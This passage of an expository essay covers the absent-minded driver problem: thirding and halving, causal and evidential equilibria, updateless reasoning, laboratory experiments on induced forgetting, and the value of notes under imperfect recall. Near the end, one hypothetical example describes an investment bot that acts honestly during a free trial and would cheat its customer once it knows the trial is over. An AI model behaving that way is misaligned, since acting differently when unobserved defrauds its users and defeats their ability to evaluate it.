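Thirding also has a puzzle, the one Grove and Halpern raised. The driver's expected payoff from the plan rises from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 at an exit, and he is certain of this rise before he sets off.

The rise comes from counting longer trips twice. In the bar, the driver's chances of ending up in the disastrous area, at home and at the motel are 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9. At an exit, they become 1/5, 4/15 and 8/15 if he counts visits, because he reaches two exits on the way home or to the motel and only one on the way to the disastrous area. A halver keeps the original probabilities, so he expects a payoff of 4/3 both in the bar and at an exit. Halving is the rule under which Schwarz finds no paradox.

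*The Forgetful Passenger* isolates the change in expectations by removing the decision about where to turn. A passenger rides in a car that leaves the road at each of two intersections with probability 1/2. He has no control over it, cannot tell the intersections apart and cannot remember passing one. At the start, the chance that the car will go past both is 1/4. At an intersection, he is twice as likely to be at the first as at the second, so he puts the chance at

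(2/3)(1/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/3.

Now suppose someone offers him a $30 ticket at the start and again at each intersection. The ticket pays $100 if the car goes past both intersections. He refuses it at the start, where he expects to lose $5 on it, but buys it at an intersection, where he expects to gain $3.33.

Since he knows at the start that he will reach an intersection and buy a ticket there, why doesn't he buy one straight away? The answer is that when he buys at the first intersection, he does not know that it is the first. A ticket is as poor a purchase there as it was at the start. At the second intersection it is a good one, because the car then has an even chance of winning him the prize. If he buys at every intersection he comes to, he holds one losing ticket half the time, two losing tickets a quarter of the time and two winning tickets a quarter of the time:

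(1/2)(−30) + (1/4)(−60) + (1/4)(200 − 60) = 5.

He gains $5 on average, so buying at intersections is also what he should have planned. That gain is a good reason not to regard his changed expectation as a mistake.

The same thing can happen without absentmindedness. Suppose a car takes one of three routes with equal probability. One route passes a church, another passes a mill, and the third passes the church and then the mill, and by then the passenger has forgotten the church. At the start, he gives the third route a probability of 1/3. He is certain to see a landmark, and whichever he sees, two routes remain possible, so he then gives the third route a probability of 1/2. *The Forgetful Passenger* includes an example with the same probabilities. Aumann, Hart and Perry find no inconsistency in either case, because the passenger's choices at the start and later are separate decisions, and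 he can plan the later one correctly in advance.

### What one choice implies about the next

Schwarz's Beauty turned the bet down because she treated her present choice as a sign of her other one. In causal decision theory, an act's value depends on what it brings about, so a driver who follows the theory holds his behaviour at the other exit fixed when he considers leaving now. In evidential decision theory, it depends on what one should expect on learning that one performs the act, so a driver who follows this theory assumes that he does the same at both exits.

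*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines an equilibrium for each theory. A rule is a causal equilibrium if the agent can never gain by acting differently on a single visit to an information set. It is an evidential equilibrium if the agent can never gain by switching to another random rule for all visits to one set and keeping the original rule at all others. Tewolde and colleagues pair causal theory with generalised thirding and evidential theory with generalised double halving, which extend counting visits and counting runs, respectively, to any decision tree. Under these pairings, the planning-optimal rule is always an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one. They credit this result to a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer on *de se* choice, meaning choice by an agent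 who may not know its own place in the world. Briggs had argued in 2010 for matching beliefs to decision theories in this way.

The causal equilibrium is the same as action-optimality, so a thirder who follows the plan has no reason to depart from it. A causal halver does, because his *a* is 2/3. For him, leaving now is worth (1/3)·4 = 4/3 and continuing is worth (2/3)·2 + (1/3)·1 = 5/3, so he would drive on.

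An evidential halver at an exit gives each kind of trip the probability that his rule gives it, and every trip includes an exit. For him, following *p* is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², exactly as it was in the bar, and the best *p* is 2/3. An evidential thirder goes wrong. A comment under Wei Dai's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), a LessWrong post with the same title as Aumann and colleagues' paper, puts *a* = 1/(1 + *p*) into the driver's expected payoff at an exit. The result is

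(8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*),

which is highest when *p* is about 0.53. The commenter accepts this formula for settling bets about the payoff if someone offers them separately at every exit. As a quantity to maximise, it counts a trip past both exits twice, although the trip pays only once.

The passenger's tickets sort the same four agents. A policy of buying at every intersection breaks even at $33.33 a ticket.

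| Decision theory | Beliefs | Driver's probability of continuing | Its payoff seen from the bar | Most the passenger would pay for a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Thirding | 2/3 | 1.333 | $33.33 |
| Evidential | Halving | 2/3 | 1.333 | $33.33 |
| Causal | Halving | about 0.74 | about 1.316 | $25 |
| Evidential | Thirding | about 0.53 | about 1.275 | $40 |

The causal halver turns down tickets that would make him money, and the evidential thirder buys tickets that lose him money. The driver's losses are small with these payoffs, but only the pairings in the top two rows guarantee that the best plan passes the test at the exit.

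In *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), Schwarz argues that all four combinations lead to interestingly different solutions. The top two rows of the table both give 2/3, but the evidential halver strictly prefers that plan to every other rule, whereas the causal thirder is merely indifferent at the exit. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an entry in an online reference work, discusses how such indifference produces 2/3 as an answer. It traces the usual reply to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death has predicted which city you will be in, so whichever you choose, you wish you had chosen the other. The reply is that a rational agent adopts the policy under which all policies look equally good. This reply is not always available. In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz describes a reading of the driver's problem that stays unstable even when the driver can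 randomise.

The evidential theory has a clearer advantage if the driver has no coin. No deterministic rule then passes the causal test. An evidential driver compares always continuing, which is worth 1, with always leaving, which is worth 0, and drives on to the motel as planned.

This result requires the evidential halver to hold odd beliefs about his coin. Another commenter under Wei Dai's post puts the halver's *a* = 1 − *p*/2 into the formula for the driver's expected payoff and finds a maximum at about 0.577 instead of 2/3. The formula assumes that a driver at the first exit will continue with probability *p*, and a halver cannot consistently believe that. In the example with 100 trips and a fair coin, he gives a weight of 50 to being at the first exit on a trip that ends there, and only 25 to being there on a longer trip. So if he supposes that he is at the first exit, about to toss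 the coin, he thinks it has a 1/3 chance of sending him on. He recovers the plan only if he accepts this. A thirder in the same position gives the coin its usual chance of 1/2.

### Equilibria that fall short of the best plan

A causal equilibrium can be much worse than the best plan. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a driver with three indistinguishable exits who gets 6 for leaving at the third and nothing otherwise. A causal driver who always leaves gets 0, but he has no reason to drive on at the first exit because he expects to leave at the second and get 0 anyway. An evidential driver assumes that a new rule would apply at all three exits, so he continues with probability 2/3 and averages 8/9.

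When the agent has just one information set, an evidential halver's test at that set is the same as the planner's problem, so only the best plan passes. This also resolves the awkward case with exits worth 7, 0 and 22, where continuing with probability 1/2 was action-optimal and appeared to have a higher expected payoff at the exit than always leaving. An evidential halver expects 6.5 from that rule and 7 from always leaving. With several information sets, however, an evidential halver can still settle on a plan that is not the best. For example, an agent that must match a first choice it has forgotten can settle on going left twice, because it could do better only by changing its rule at two sets at once. This case involves no absentmindedness, so the causal and evidential tests coincide.

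Causal theory is also harder to reconcile with the best plan when somebody else predicts the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a smaller visible sum behind. Causal theory recommends taking both, since the box is already full or empty, while evidential theory and planning in advance recommend taking one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with the possibility that the agent is in a simulation the predictor runs to make its prediction. If so, its choice could cause the predictor to fill the box, and causal theory might favour taking one. The agent is then in something like the driver's position, since it may be making the same choice in either of two places. They study how far such changes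 in self-locating belief can be generalised.

### Carrying out the plan without deciding again

Wei Dai asks why Aumann and colleagues needed a separate calculation at the exit when the driver could remember the best plan, or work it out again from the beginning, and carry it out. Updateless decision theory gives the same answer. An updateless agent chooses the response to each possible input that would do best across the whole problem, and gives that response when the input arrives, without choosing again based on where it now thinks it is.

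Wei Dai writes the driver's problem as a short program that runs the agent's decision procedure up to twice, with a random input each time. The payoff is 0 if the first run returns "exit", 4 if only the second does, and 1 if neither does. The agent examines the program and finds that the average payoff is highest if the procedure returns "exit" for a third of its possible inputs, no matter which third. Arbital adds that it would be strange for the reasonable choice at an exit to differ from the best policy, or even to require different reasoning.

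Aumann and colleagues also arrive at 2/3, though by a more roundabout method. Their test can accept inferior rules alongside the best one, and it recommends no action to a driver without a coin. The updateless driver has an answer in both cases.

A more serious difficulty, which Wei Dai raises himself, is that the theory makes no use of the probability of being at the first exit, so he finds it unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. One commenter argues that this probability depends on the driver's rule and so cannot help him choose it, a view Piccione and Rubinstein had considered. Milano and Perea discuss the same dependence in *Rational updating at the crossroads*. They contrast a model in which the driver reasons about his own absentmindedness before setting off, where his acts do not affect the uncertain facts, with one in which he is uncertain about his position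 on the road, which his acts do affect.

Another commenter describes a solution by the economist Uzi Segal, published in 2000, that keeps the probability and still recovers the plan. Let *V* be what the driver thinks it is worth to be at an exit. If he is at the first exit and continues, he will come to another exit and, having forgotten this one, will again value his position at *V*. If he is at the second, he gets 4 − 3*p* on average. So

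*V* = *apV* + (1 − *a*)(4 − 3*p*).

With the thirder's *a* = 1/(1 + *p*), this simplifies to *V* = 4*p* − 3*p*², the expected payoff calculated at the bar, which is highest at *p* = 2/3. It is debatable whether *V* is the right value to give the second exit, since the driver's actual prospects there are different. But the calculation shows that a driver can hold thirder beliefs, use them at the exit, and still follow the plan.

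An updateless driver can still use evidence about where he is. Wei Dai gives an example in which each exit shows a clue, "X" or "Y". Both exits show "X" with probability 0.49, both show "Y" with probability 0.49, and the first shows "X" and the second "Y" with probability 0.02. The best plan is to continue with probability 0.681 on seeing "X" and 0.653 on seeing "Y", which gives an average payoff of 1.3339, compared with 1.3333 for ignoring the clue. A clue cannot lower the value of the driver's best plan if he may choose a separate probability for each clue, because he can always choose the same probability for both. Another participant in the discussion had calculated that he should ignore a clue this weak, but that calculation assumed he would always continue on one clue and always exit on the other.

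The same participant worries that the answer improves a decision procedure by adding noise to it. A reply points out that noise helps here only because the problem rules out the best deterministic procedure. A further comment questions how much memory the driver has given up if he randomises with a pseudo-random number generator. The generator has to store a number that changes each time he uses it, or it would return the same output at both exits. That number is a record of the exits he has passed, although he cannot read it as a count.

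## Laboratory tests with people made to forget

Economists have put people in the driver's position to see whether they keep to their plans. The results can show whether people who lose track of where they are leave more often than they planned to. They cannot settle which rule is rational, because a theory of what the driver ought to do can be right even if people do something else. This kind of forgetting is fairly common outside the laboratory. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, mention that the mothers of two of them take a daily blood pressure pill and often cannot remember whether they have already taken it.

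The main obstacle is that participants normally remember what they have done. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics can neither induce absent-mindedness nor control for it. They thought narcotics might work, but did not try them. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, also suggested hypnosis and "a series of swift blows to the head". Researchers have instead split the driver's role between two people, distracted participants, or shown them so many similar maps that they lost track.

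The experiments mostly use payoffs other than 0, 4 and 1, so the predictions have to be worked out again. Let the first exit pay *f*, the second *s* and driving on *m*. The slope of the planned payoff is then (*s* − *f*) − 2(*s* − *m*)*p*, and the planning-optimal probability of continuing is

*p* = (*s* − *f*)/(2(*s* − *m*)).

A driver who resets his whole rule at each exit counts the loss at the second exit once more, which turns the 2 into a 3. The time-consistent probability is therefore two-thirds of the planning-optimal one, as 4/9 is two-thirds of 2/3. (If the formula for either rule gives 1 or more, that rule is to continue always.)

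### One driver made of two people

Huck and Müller tested Gilboa's two-agent version of the problem. Two participants formed a team and received the same payoff. Each made the decision at one exit without knowing which exit it was.

When Huck and Müller kept re-pairing players at random, choices came close to the equilibrium in which both partners follow the plan from the bar. Pairs that stayed together learned to coordinate on Gilboa's other equilibrium, in which one partner leaves and the other continues.

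The strangers' choices therefore lay near the planning-optimal rule, but we cannot tell from this design whether one absent-minded person would choose the same way. Each participant controlled a single exit, so nobody could reset a rule for both, and the time-consistent rule was never likely to describe their choices. Levati and colleagues also point out that the experimenters did not ask anyone for a plan.

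Deck and Sarangi also object that a participant who leaves at the first exit decides the partner's payoff too, and takes away the partner's chance to make a choice that matters. Other experiments suggest that people like to give others that chance. If so, splitting the driver's role between two people makes them leave less often than they would alone.

### Forgetting through distraction

Deck and Sarangi tried to make single participants forget. They gave handheld computers to 54 students at the University of Arkansas, often in busy places such as the student union. In each of 30 five-second periods, the screen showed a road map with three payoffs between $1 and $5, next to a letter that the participant was paid 10 cents to match. Each of 15 maps appeared twice, but never in a row. The participant's first answer, "exit" or "stay", applied to the first exit on that map, and the second answer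 applied to the second exit. The map came back even if the participant had already taken the first exit.

Participants then took a memory test that paid 25 cents for each correct answer. Excluding the maps from the first and last periods, they correctly sorted 7.53 of 14 maps into old and new on average, when guessing would have given 7. They recognised 63% of the old maps but also claimed to have seen 55% of the new ones. Their choices are better evidence of what they remembered while driving than the test, because a map could return within a minute and the test came later. Someone who recognised a returning map could have earned the highest payoff by staying the first time and leaving the second. On the map closest to the driver's problem, 14% did this and 14% did the opposite.

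That map paid $1, $5 and $2, which is the driver's problem with a dollar added to each payoff. Of the 51 participants who answered both times, 51% left on both occasions and 22% stayed on both. Overall, they stayed about 35% of the time, compared with a planning-optimal rate of 67% and a time-consistent rate of 44%. On a second map, with payoffs of $2, $5 and $3, they stayed about 26% of the time, compared with predictions of 75% and 50%. On both maps, participants stayed less often than either rule predicts, though their choices were closer to the time-consistent rule. They averaged about $1.76 on the first map, where always staying would have paid $2.

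The 35% is an average over people who behaved differently, and should not be read as a random rule that any of them followed. If everyone had stayed with probability 0.35 each time, about 54% would have given the same answer twice, but about 72% did.

A more serious problem is that participants also left too often on maps where the planning-optimal and time-consistent rules agree. On a map that paid $2, $5 and $4, staying every time was correct under both rules, yet 64% took the first exit. Only 37% did so on a map where each payoff was a dollar lower. Deck and Sarangi find this perplexing. It means that something besides the driver's reasoning was making people leave, so the low rates of staying on the other maps are weak evidence for the time-consistent rule.

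After the memory test, participants programmed a car for four of the maps by giving it one command, "exit" or "stay", for both exits. This was meant to reveal their plans. On the map closest to the driver's problem, 54% told the car to stay although they had taken the first exit themselves, and only 24% sent the car to where they had ended up. Levati and colleagues object that participants could vary their answers between exits while driving, but the car could not. Someone who followed the best random rule while driving, staying with probability 2/3 at each exit, would have taken the first exit a third of the time and still told the car to stay, since that is the better of the two commands. Some of the 54% may therefore never have changed their minds. Deck and Sarangi published a journal version of the work, *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab*, in 2009.

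### Choosing the odds in advance and at the exit

Levati and colleagues gave participants the same options at both stages. Their 144 students in Jena chose how many of 100 balls in an imaginary urn to mark "exit" rather than "continue", and the computer drew one, a method similar to one Huck and Müller had used. In the planning stage, participants filled one urn for each map, and the computer made a new draw from it at each exit. In the action stage, each map came up twice, and participants filled a new urn each time, which applied to only one exit.

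The experiment used 14 sets of payoffs, and in ten of them the plan conflicted with the time-consistent rule. Each set appeared on four background colours to make the maps harder to tell apart. Filler maps brought the action stage to 144 choices. Levati and colleagues set no time limit, because they wanted deliberate decisions and time pressure favours intuitive ones.

The experiment produced forgetting in two ways. Half the participants had too many maps to keep track of (induced forgetting). For the others, the computer decided at random which of the two urns governed which exit, so they could not have known where they were even with a perfect memory (imposed forgetting). In each half, some participants also had to guess which exit they were at every time they made a choice, and to bet on the guess.

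The table shows the average probability of continuing, in per cent, for two sets of payoffs. The payoffs 0, 40 and 10 are ten times the driver's, so the planning-optimal rate is 67% and the time-consistent rate is 44%. For the payoffs 20, 50 and 30, these rates are 75% and 50%.

| Forgetting | Planned (0, 40, 10) | At the exit (0, 40, 10) | Planned (20, 50, 30) | At the exit (20, 50, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
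| Induced, with guesses | 78 | 44 | 63 | 42 |
| Induced, without guesses | 77 | 53 | 64 | 50 |
| Imposed, with guesses | 74 | 69 | 61 | 56 |
| Imposed, without guesses | 80 | 76 | 64 | 58 |

In all four groups and for all ten sets of payoffs, participants continued less often at the exit than they had planned. On average, they continued at 69% of the planned rate when the forgetting was induced and 85% when it was imposed. The figure would be 100% if they kept to their plan, and 67% if they moved from the best plan to the time-consistent rule.

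The 44% in the top row matches the time-consistent rule exactly, but this is weak evidence for the rule. The same people had planned 78%, well above the best plan of 67%, and the groups with imposed forgetting stayed closer to 67% than to 44%. The other payoffs show the same split. The rate at the exit was nearer the time-consistent rule in 15 of 20 comparisons with induced forgetting, and nearer the planning-optimal rule in 15 of 20 with imposed forgetting.

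The participants with induced forgetting may have remembered more than they were supposed to. Someone who always knew which exit they were at would continue at the first and leave at the second, continuing 50% of the time on average, so partial memory would pull a planned 78% down towards 50%. But Levati and colleagues estimate that true recall changed the probability of continuing by only 2 or 3 percentage points. With the payoffs 30, 50 and 10, these participants planned to continue 40% and 45% of the time but did so 28% and 31% of the time. Recall cannot explain that drop, because it would have pulled the rates up.

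### What the gap does and does not separate

The gap between plan and choice is good evidence that people did not carry out their own plans, but it is less clear that they left for the reason Piccione and Rubinstein describe. On Aumann and colleagues' account, a driver who expects to follow the best plan at the other exit does equally well with any urn at this one. A driver who expects to continue there with probability 0.78, which is too often, does best to leave here. With the driver's payoffs, someone who had planned badly might therefore leave more often than planned without trying to control both exits.

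The payoffs 20, 50 and 30 are more informative. Participants planned to continue about 63% of the time, less than the best rate of 75%. If they expected to do the same at the other exit, then by Aumann and colleagues' calculation they should always continue at this one. Instead, all four groups continued less often than they had planned, though with imposed forgetting the difference was only about five percentage points and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

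Participants also had little to lose by choosing badly. With the driver's payoffs, switching from the planning-optimal rule to the time-consistent rule at both exits cost about one euro cent per map. The planning stage always came first, so practice or tiredness could also have contributed to the change.

A general drift towards leaving would not explain the results with payoffs of 50, 10 and 30, where both rules require leaving at once for the 50. Participants gave continuing an average probability of 2% in the planning stage but 23% in the action stage. Levati and colleagues suggest that people partly behave as if they knew they were at the second exit, where continuing pays 30 and leaving pays 10. With the driver's payoffs, the same tendency makes them leave. It would also help explain why so many of Deck and Sarangi's participants left when the payoffs were $2, $5 and $4, since leaving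 is better at the second exit there too.

Participants' guesses about which exit they were at support the same conclusion. When the forgetting was imposed, these guesses were no more accurate than a coin toss. Yet with the driver's payoffs, participants continued with probability 0.75 when they guessed the first exit and 0.59 when they guessed the second. The time-consistent rule weighs both possibilities and gives a single probability for the whole information set, so under that rule the probability would not depend on the guess.

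Levati and colleagues conclude that real decisions under absentmindedness are prone to time-inconsistency when people cannot commit themselves. Their data support this conclusion, which doesn't depend on people having worked out the time-consistent rule. Salaghe, Papadovasilaki and colleagues (2020) later used the driver's problem as the framework for a laboratory experiment on how people in the United States allocate their retirement savings.

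## How a reliable note changes the problem

The experimenters needed participants who could not keep track of where they were. Outside the laboratory, the driver could keep track by moving a coin from his left pocket to his right as he drives past an exit. At each exit, he continues if the coin is in his left pocket and leaves if it is in his right. He gets home every time, for a payoff of 4.

### A mark at the first exit

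The coin in the driver's pocket is a note. To model a note in a decision tree, we add an action in which the agent chooses a mark to leave, and we let the agent observe that mark at a later point. Points that the agent could not tell apart then fall into separate information sets if they follow different marks. The chance moves and payoffs stay the same. In the driver's tree, the mark splits the single information set into two, with one exit in each, so he can plan a different action for each exit.

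The value of a note is the best planned payoff with it minus the best planned payoff without it. For the driver, that is

4 − 4/3 = 8/3,

or 3 if he has no way to randomise. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, model extra memory in a similar way. They keep the tree and its payoffs and split the information sets just enough to give the agent perfect recall. They measure the gain as a ratio, which for the driver is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. The ratio depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to each of the driver's payoffs leaves the difference at 8/3 but lowers the ratio to about 1.24.

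Berker and colleagues also use the shape of the tree to work out how large the ratio can be. If a single agent faces no chance moves, the ratio is at most 1 divided by the highest probability with which the agent can reach its best outcome without the extra memory. The driver can get home at most a quarter of the time, so his limit is 4, and he would reach it if the motel were worth nothing. The limit rises quickly in longer problems. In one of their examples, an agent called Lenny has to go left several times and then right the same number of times, but his memory is wiped after each move. With ten moves, he succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, whereas with perfect recall he always succeeds.

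A reliable note cannot lower a single agent's best planned payoff if writing it carries no penalty, because the agent can plan to ignore it. A note also cannot give the agent more than perfect recall would, because the agent can only write down what it knows at the time. In another example from Berker and colleagues, the best plan is worth 2/3, and perfect recall raises this to 3/2. The agent would get 2 if it could also see a chance move that it never observes, but no note to itself could raise the payoff above 3/2.

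The note also ends the driver's conflict. When he finds the coin in his left pocket, he is certain that he is at the first exit, so *a* = 1. The whole trip is still ahead of him, so the best rule at the exit is the same as the best rule in the bar. When he finds the coin in his right pocket, leaving gets him 4 and driving on gets him 1. He doesn't want to change his plan at either exit.

### Why perfect recall brings agreement

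Plan and choice agree in this way in every problem with perfect recall. Suppose an agent reaches an information set and considers changing its rule from there on. It has taken the same actions on the way to every point in the set, so its rule has affected the probability of reaching each point by the same factor, and the relative probabilities of the points depend only on chance moves. Its later information sets also lie wholly after this one, because an agent with perfect recall will always know that it was here. A change made now therefore has no effect on runs that don't pass through this set.

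The planned payoff is then a constant plus

(chance of reaching the set) × (expected payoff on arrival),

and a new rule for the remainder alters only the second factor. If the new rule looks better on arrival, it would have made the plan better too, so the best plan never looks improvable at a set the agent actually reaches. The converse also holds. Nothing but chance comes before the agent's first information sets, so a rule that is best for the remainder at each of those is best overall.

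Both steps fail for the driver without a note, because his rule determines how often he reaches the second exit, and a new rule adopted at one exit also applies at the other.

### A mark that nobody reads

So far the driver has always moved the coin. If he can choose not to move it, he can also reach the second exit with the coin still in his left pocket. The tree therefore still contains absentmindedness, but a driver who plans always to move the coin can still infer from finding it in his left pocket that he is at the first exit.

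A driver with a worse habit may not correct it. Suppose he never moves the coin, continues with probability 2/3, and would drive on if he found the coin in his right pocket. At an exit, with *a* = 3/5, leaving and continuing without moving the coin are each worth 8/5. If he moves the coin and continues, he ends up at the motel whichever exit this is, for a payoff of 1. He has no reason to move the coin because he would drive on when he found it, and since he never moves it, he has no reason to change that response. The habit is therefore action-optimal, even though using the note well would raise his expected payoff by 8/3.

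Time consistency rules this habit out, because it lets the driver replace the writing and the reading together. Moving the coin now and leaving when he finds it moved is worth

(3/5)·4 + (2/5)·1 = 14/5,

well above 8/5. Always moving the coin and then leaving is in fact the only time-consistent rule he has. The criterion that led him away from his best plan when he had no note now leads him to it.

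Berker and colleagues also find that extra memory can add a bad equilibrium, even when it gives the agent perfect recall. In their example, the only equilibrium without the extra memory is the best plan, but with it there is a second, much worse one. In that equilibrium, the agent avoids a certain point because it would choose badly there, and because it never reaches that point, it has no reason to change the choice. To exclude such cases, they require the agent's rule to be the limit of rules that take every action with some positive probability, so that the agent has to consider every point it could have reached. Only the best plan meets this requirement under perfect recall, but a bad equilibrium can still appear with partial memory, which is what most notes provide.

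### A coin seen and forgotten

Notes can also help an agent that is not absentminded. Suppose someone sees the result of a fair coin toss. He can stop and take 2, or go on and later name the side that came up, getting 3 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. By then, he will have forgotten what he saw.

| Rule | Payoff after heads | Payoff after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
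| Always go on, name tails | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Stop after heads, go on after tails, name tails | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Go on, write down the side, name what the note records | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a note, the best he can do is follow the third rule or its mirror image, with heads and tails exchanged. But when he sees heads, he would rather go on and name heads, to get 3 instead of 2. No rule is time-consistent here, because he wants a rule that names heads after heads and tails after tails, but he can have only one rule for the naming point.

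A one-bit note, which has two possible states, raises his payoff to 3, so it is worth 1/2. He could mark the paper after heads and leave it blank after tails. As long as marks never go missing, he can infer tails from a blank paper. His later choices then match his plan, because he gets 3, the most he can get, after either heads or tails.

### Facts and orders

His note could read "it was heads" or "name heads", since either version splits the naming point in the same way. In the tree a note is only a mark, and the agent's rule for reading it determines what follows.

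A note that describes the facts and a note that gives an order differ most in length when the facts take long to describe and the choice is simple. For example, an officer may be able to order the artillery to fire but not to describe the enemy's position. If the gunners can only fire or hold, the order takes one bit however complicated the battlefield is. An order therefore helps when space is short, and in effect it lets the agent make the later decision early, while it still has the information. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that an agent who can wait to see the chance move before deciding what to name does better than one who has to decide at the outset. They think a complete model should specify whether the agent can choose when to decide, and how far its present knowledge can influence its later choice. A tree that includes the note as an action specifies the second.

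An order does worse than a statement of fact when the reader knows something the writer did not. Suppose that at the naming point the agent sees a second fair coin, and gets 3 for correctly saying whether it matches the first. A one-bit note of how the first coin fell gets him 3 every time. A one-bit order to say "match" is right half the time, for an average of 1.5, so he would do better to stop and take 2. The writer could instead leave a conditional order, "say 'match' if the second coin shows heads, otherwise 'differ'", but the reader can then tell that the first coin showed heads. An order that covers everything the reader might see must contain every fact that bears on the choice.

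A reader can sometimes, but not always, infer the facts from an order. Someone who knows the writer's rule and reads "name heads" knows how the coin fell. But the gunners who receive an order to fire learn only that the enemy is in one of the positions that call for firing. If conditions have changed since, they have little information for judging whether the order still makes sense.

### What the agent can work out for itself

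An agent does not need a note about everything it will forget. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and 0 otherwise, so it plans to go right both times. At the second choice it can infer from its plan that it went right, so a record of the first choice would not raise its payoff. Berker and colleagues prove that perfect recall never raises a single agent's best planned payoff if the problem has no chance moves and no absentmindedness.

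The inference depends on the agent having done what it planned. Suppose that one time in ten it accidentally goes left at the first choice. Without a record, it goes right at the second choice and averages 1.8. With a record, it can follow an accidental left with another left and average 1.9. The slip acts as a chance move whose result the agent observes and then forgets.

Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 2 describes a class of problems in which forgetting one's own actions causes no conflict. Problems in this class meet two conditions. The agent is not absentminded, and whenever the paths to two points in the same information set first split at a chance move, both paths pass through the same information sets. In every such problem, a random rule is planning-optimal if and only if it is time-consistent. The coin problem fails the second condition because one path to the naming point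 passes through "saw heads" and the other through "saw tails".

Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, describes Piccione and Rubinstein's result in terms of occurrence memory, a condition due to Okada. An agent with occurrence memory recalls everything it observed but may forget what it did. Under a weaker condition, A-loss recall, the agent may also forget observations, but only if it has forgotten an action along with them. Formally, for any two points in the same information set, either the agent has the same history of information sets and actions at both, or at some earlier information set it took one action on the way to one point and a different action on the way to the other. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) describes this as a requirement that every loss of information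 can be traced back to the agent forgetting one of its own actions. A-loss recall rules out absentmindedness.

Suppose a traveller chooses between a coast road and a hill road. On the coast road he comes to a lighthouse and decides whether to stop there. Both roads lead to an inn, and when he arrives he has forgotten which road he took and whether he saw a lighthouse. He lacks occurrence memory because he has forgotten an observation. But he still has A-loss recall, because he knows which road he planned to take and can infer from this whether he saw the lighthouse.

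Piccione and Rubinstein's own condition also allows for this traveller, because the two paths split at his choice rather than at a chance move. It no longer allows for him if we add weather that he never sees, because the paths "rain, coast road" and "no rain, hill road" split at the weather, and only one of them passes the lighthouse. The weather doesn't change what he can infer, and A-loss recall still holds.

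Kline (2002), in *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency*, proved that A-loss recall is enough for planning-optimal and time-consistent rules to coincide. He also proved that whenever a tree violates A-loss recall, some assignment of payoffs to its ends makes the two kinds of rule differ. A-loss recall is minimal in this sense. Much like Isbell's result on randomising, this result is about trees, and with particular payoffs an agent with a worse memory may face no conflict. For example, if naming the coin correctly paid 1 instead of 3, the agent would always stop, and seeing heads would not tempt him to do otherwise.

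Forgetting of this kind is harmless because an agent following a deterministic plan can work out its forgotten actions from the plan. Under A-loss recall, if two points have different histories for the agent but it can't tell them apart, reaching them requires different actions at some earlier information set. A deterministic plan chooses only one of those actions, so an agent following it can reach at most one of the two points. Čermák and colleagues use this to show that the agent can produce exactly the same behaviour with deterministic plans as it could with perfect recall. By Isbell's result, randomising doesn't help the agent in either case, so its best planned payoff is the same in both, and no note about the past can raise it.

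The same fact explains why plan and choice agree. When an agent changes its rule at one information set, the new rule may also govern runs that never passed through that set. For example, the new instruction "name heads" would also govern runs where the coin fell tails. Piccione and Rubinstein's proof first splits the later information sets so that the change applies only where the agent intends it. If the change improves the result in the split problem, some deterministic rule does at least as well there. Such a rule never reaches both halves of a split set, so the agent can also follow it in the original problem, which means the old plan was not the best.

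An agent with a short memory should therefore give recording its observations priority over recording the actions it took as planned. A record that leaves it with A-loss recall is enough to make its plan and its choices agree, whatever the payoffs, so it doesn't need a full diary. Actions it might repeat are an exception. Someone who knows they planned to take today's pill may still not know whether they have taken it, so a tick on the calendar is useful.

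### Records in the presence of other people

If there is an opponent, an action that the agent planned to choose at random is also worth recording. Bob, who must confirm an advance move he has forgotten, has A-loss recall. Suppose winning is worth 1 to him and losing or forfeiting 0. If he tosses a coin separately for the move and the confirmation, he guarantees himself a 1/4 chance of winning. If he tosses once, writes down the result and copies it on the day, he guarantees himself a 1/2 chance. The note is worth 1/4 to him because it records how the coin landed, which he cannot work out from his plan. Tossing once to choose between the plans "heads twice" and "tails twice" has the same effect only if he remembers which plan he drew.

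Extra memory can also do harm once others know about it. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot called Bobble, whose customer Alice starts with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the relationship ends and Alice gets small compensation. If it cheats later, it keeps her money. When Bobble cannot remember whether the trial is over, it does best to behave honestly at both stages, so Alice can safely invest. With perfect recall, it would wait until the trial was over and then cheat. Alice foresees this and walks away, which leaves both worse off. Promising to ignore its memory would not help Bobble, since Alice has no reason to believe it.

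### Remembering a change of mind

All these inferences assume that the agent remembers its plan. An agent with perfect recall would not need to. As Halpern and Pass (2022) point out in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, it could work out the best plan again at each information set and, if several moves were equally good, take any of them. But an agent that forgets the coin has two best plans, one that names heads and one that names tails, and working them out again does not tell it which one it was following. If it is as likely to name the wrong side as the right one, going on is worth 1.5, and it should stop whatever it sees. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might do this in a similar example with a tie. Remembering the plan is then worth 1/2, because it raises the payoff from 2 to 2.5. A fixed rule for breaking ties, such as always preferring heads, would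 work just as well.

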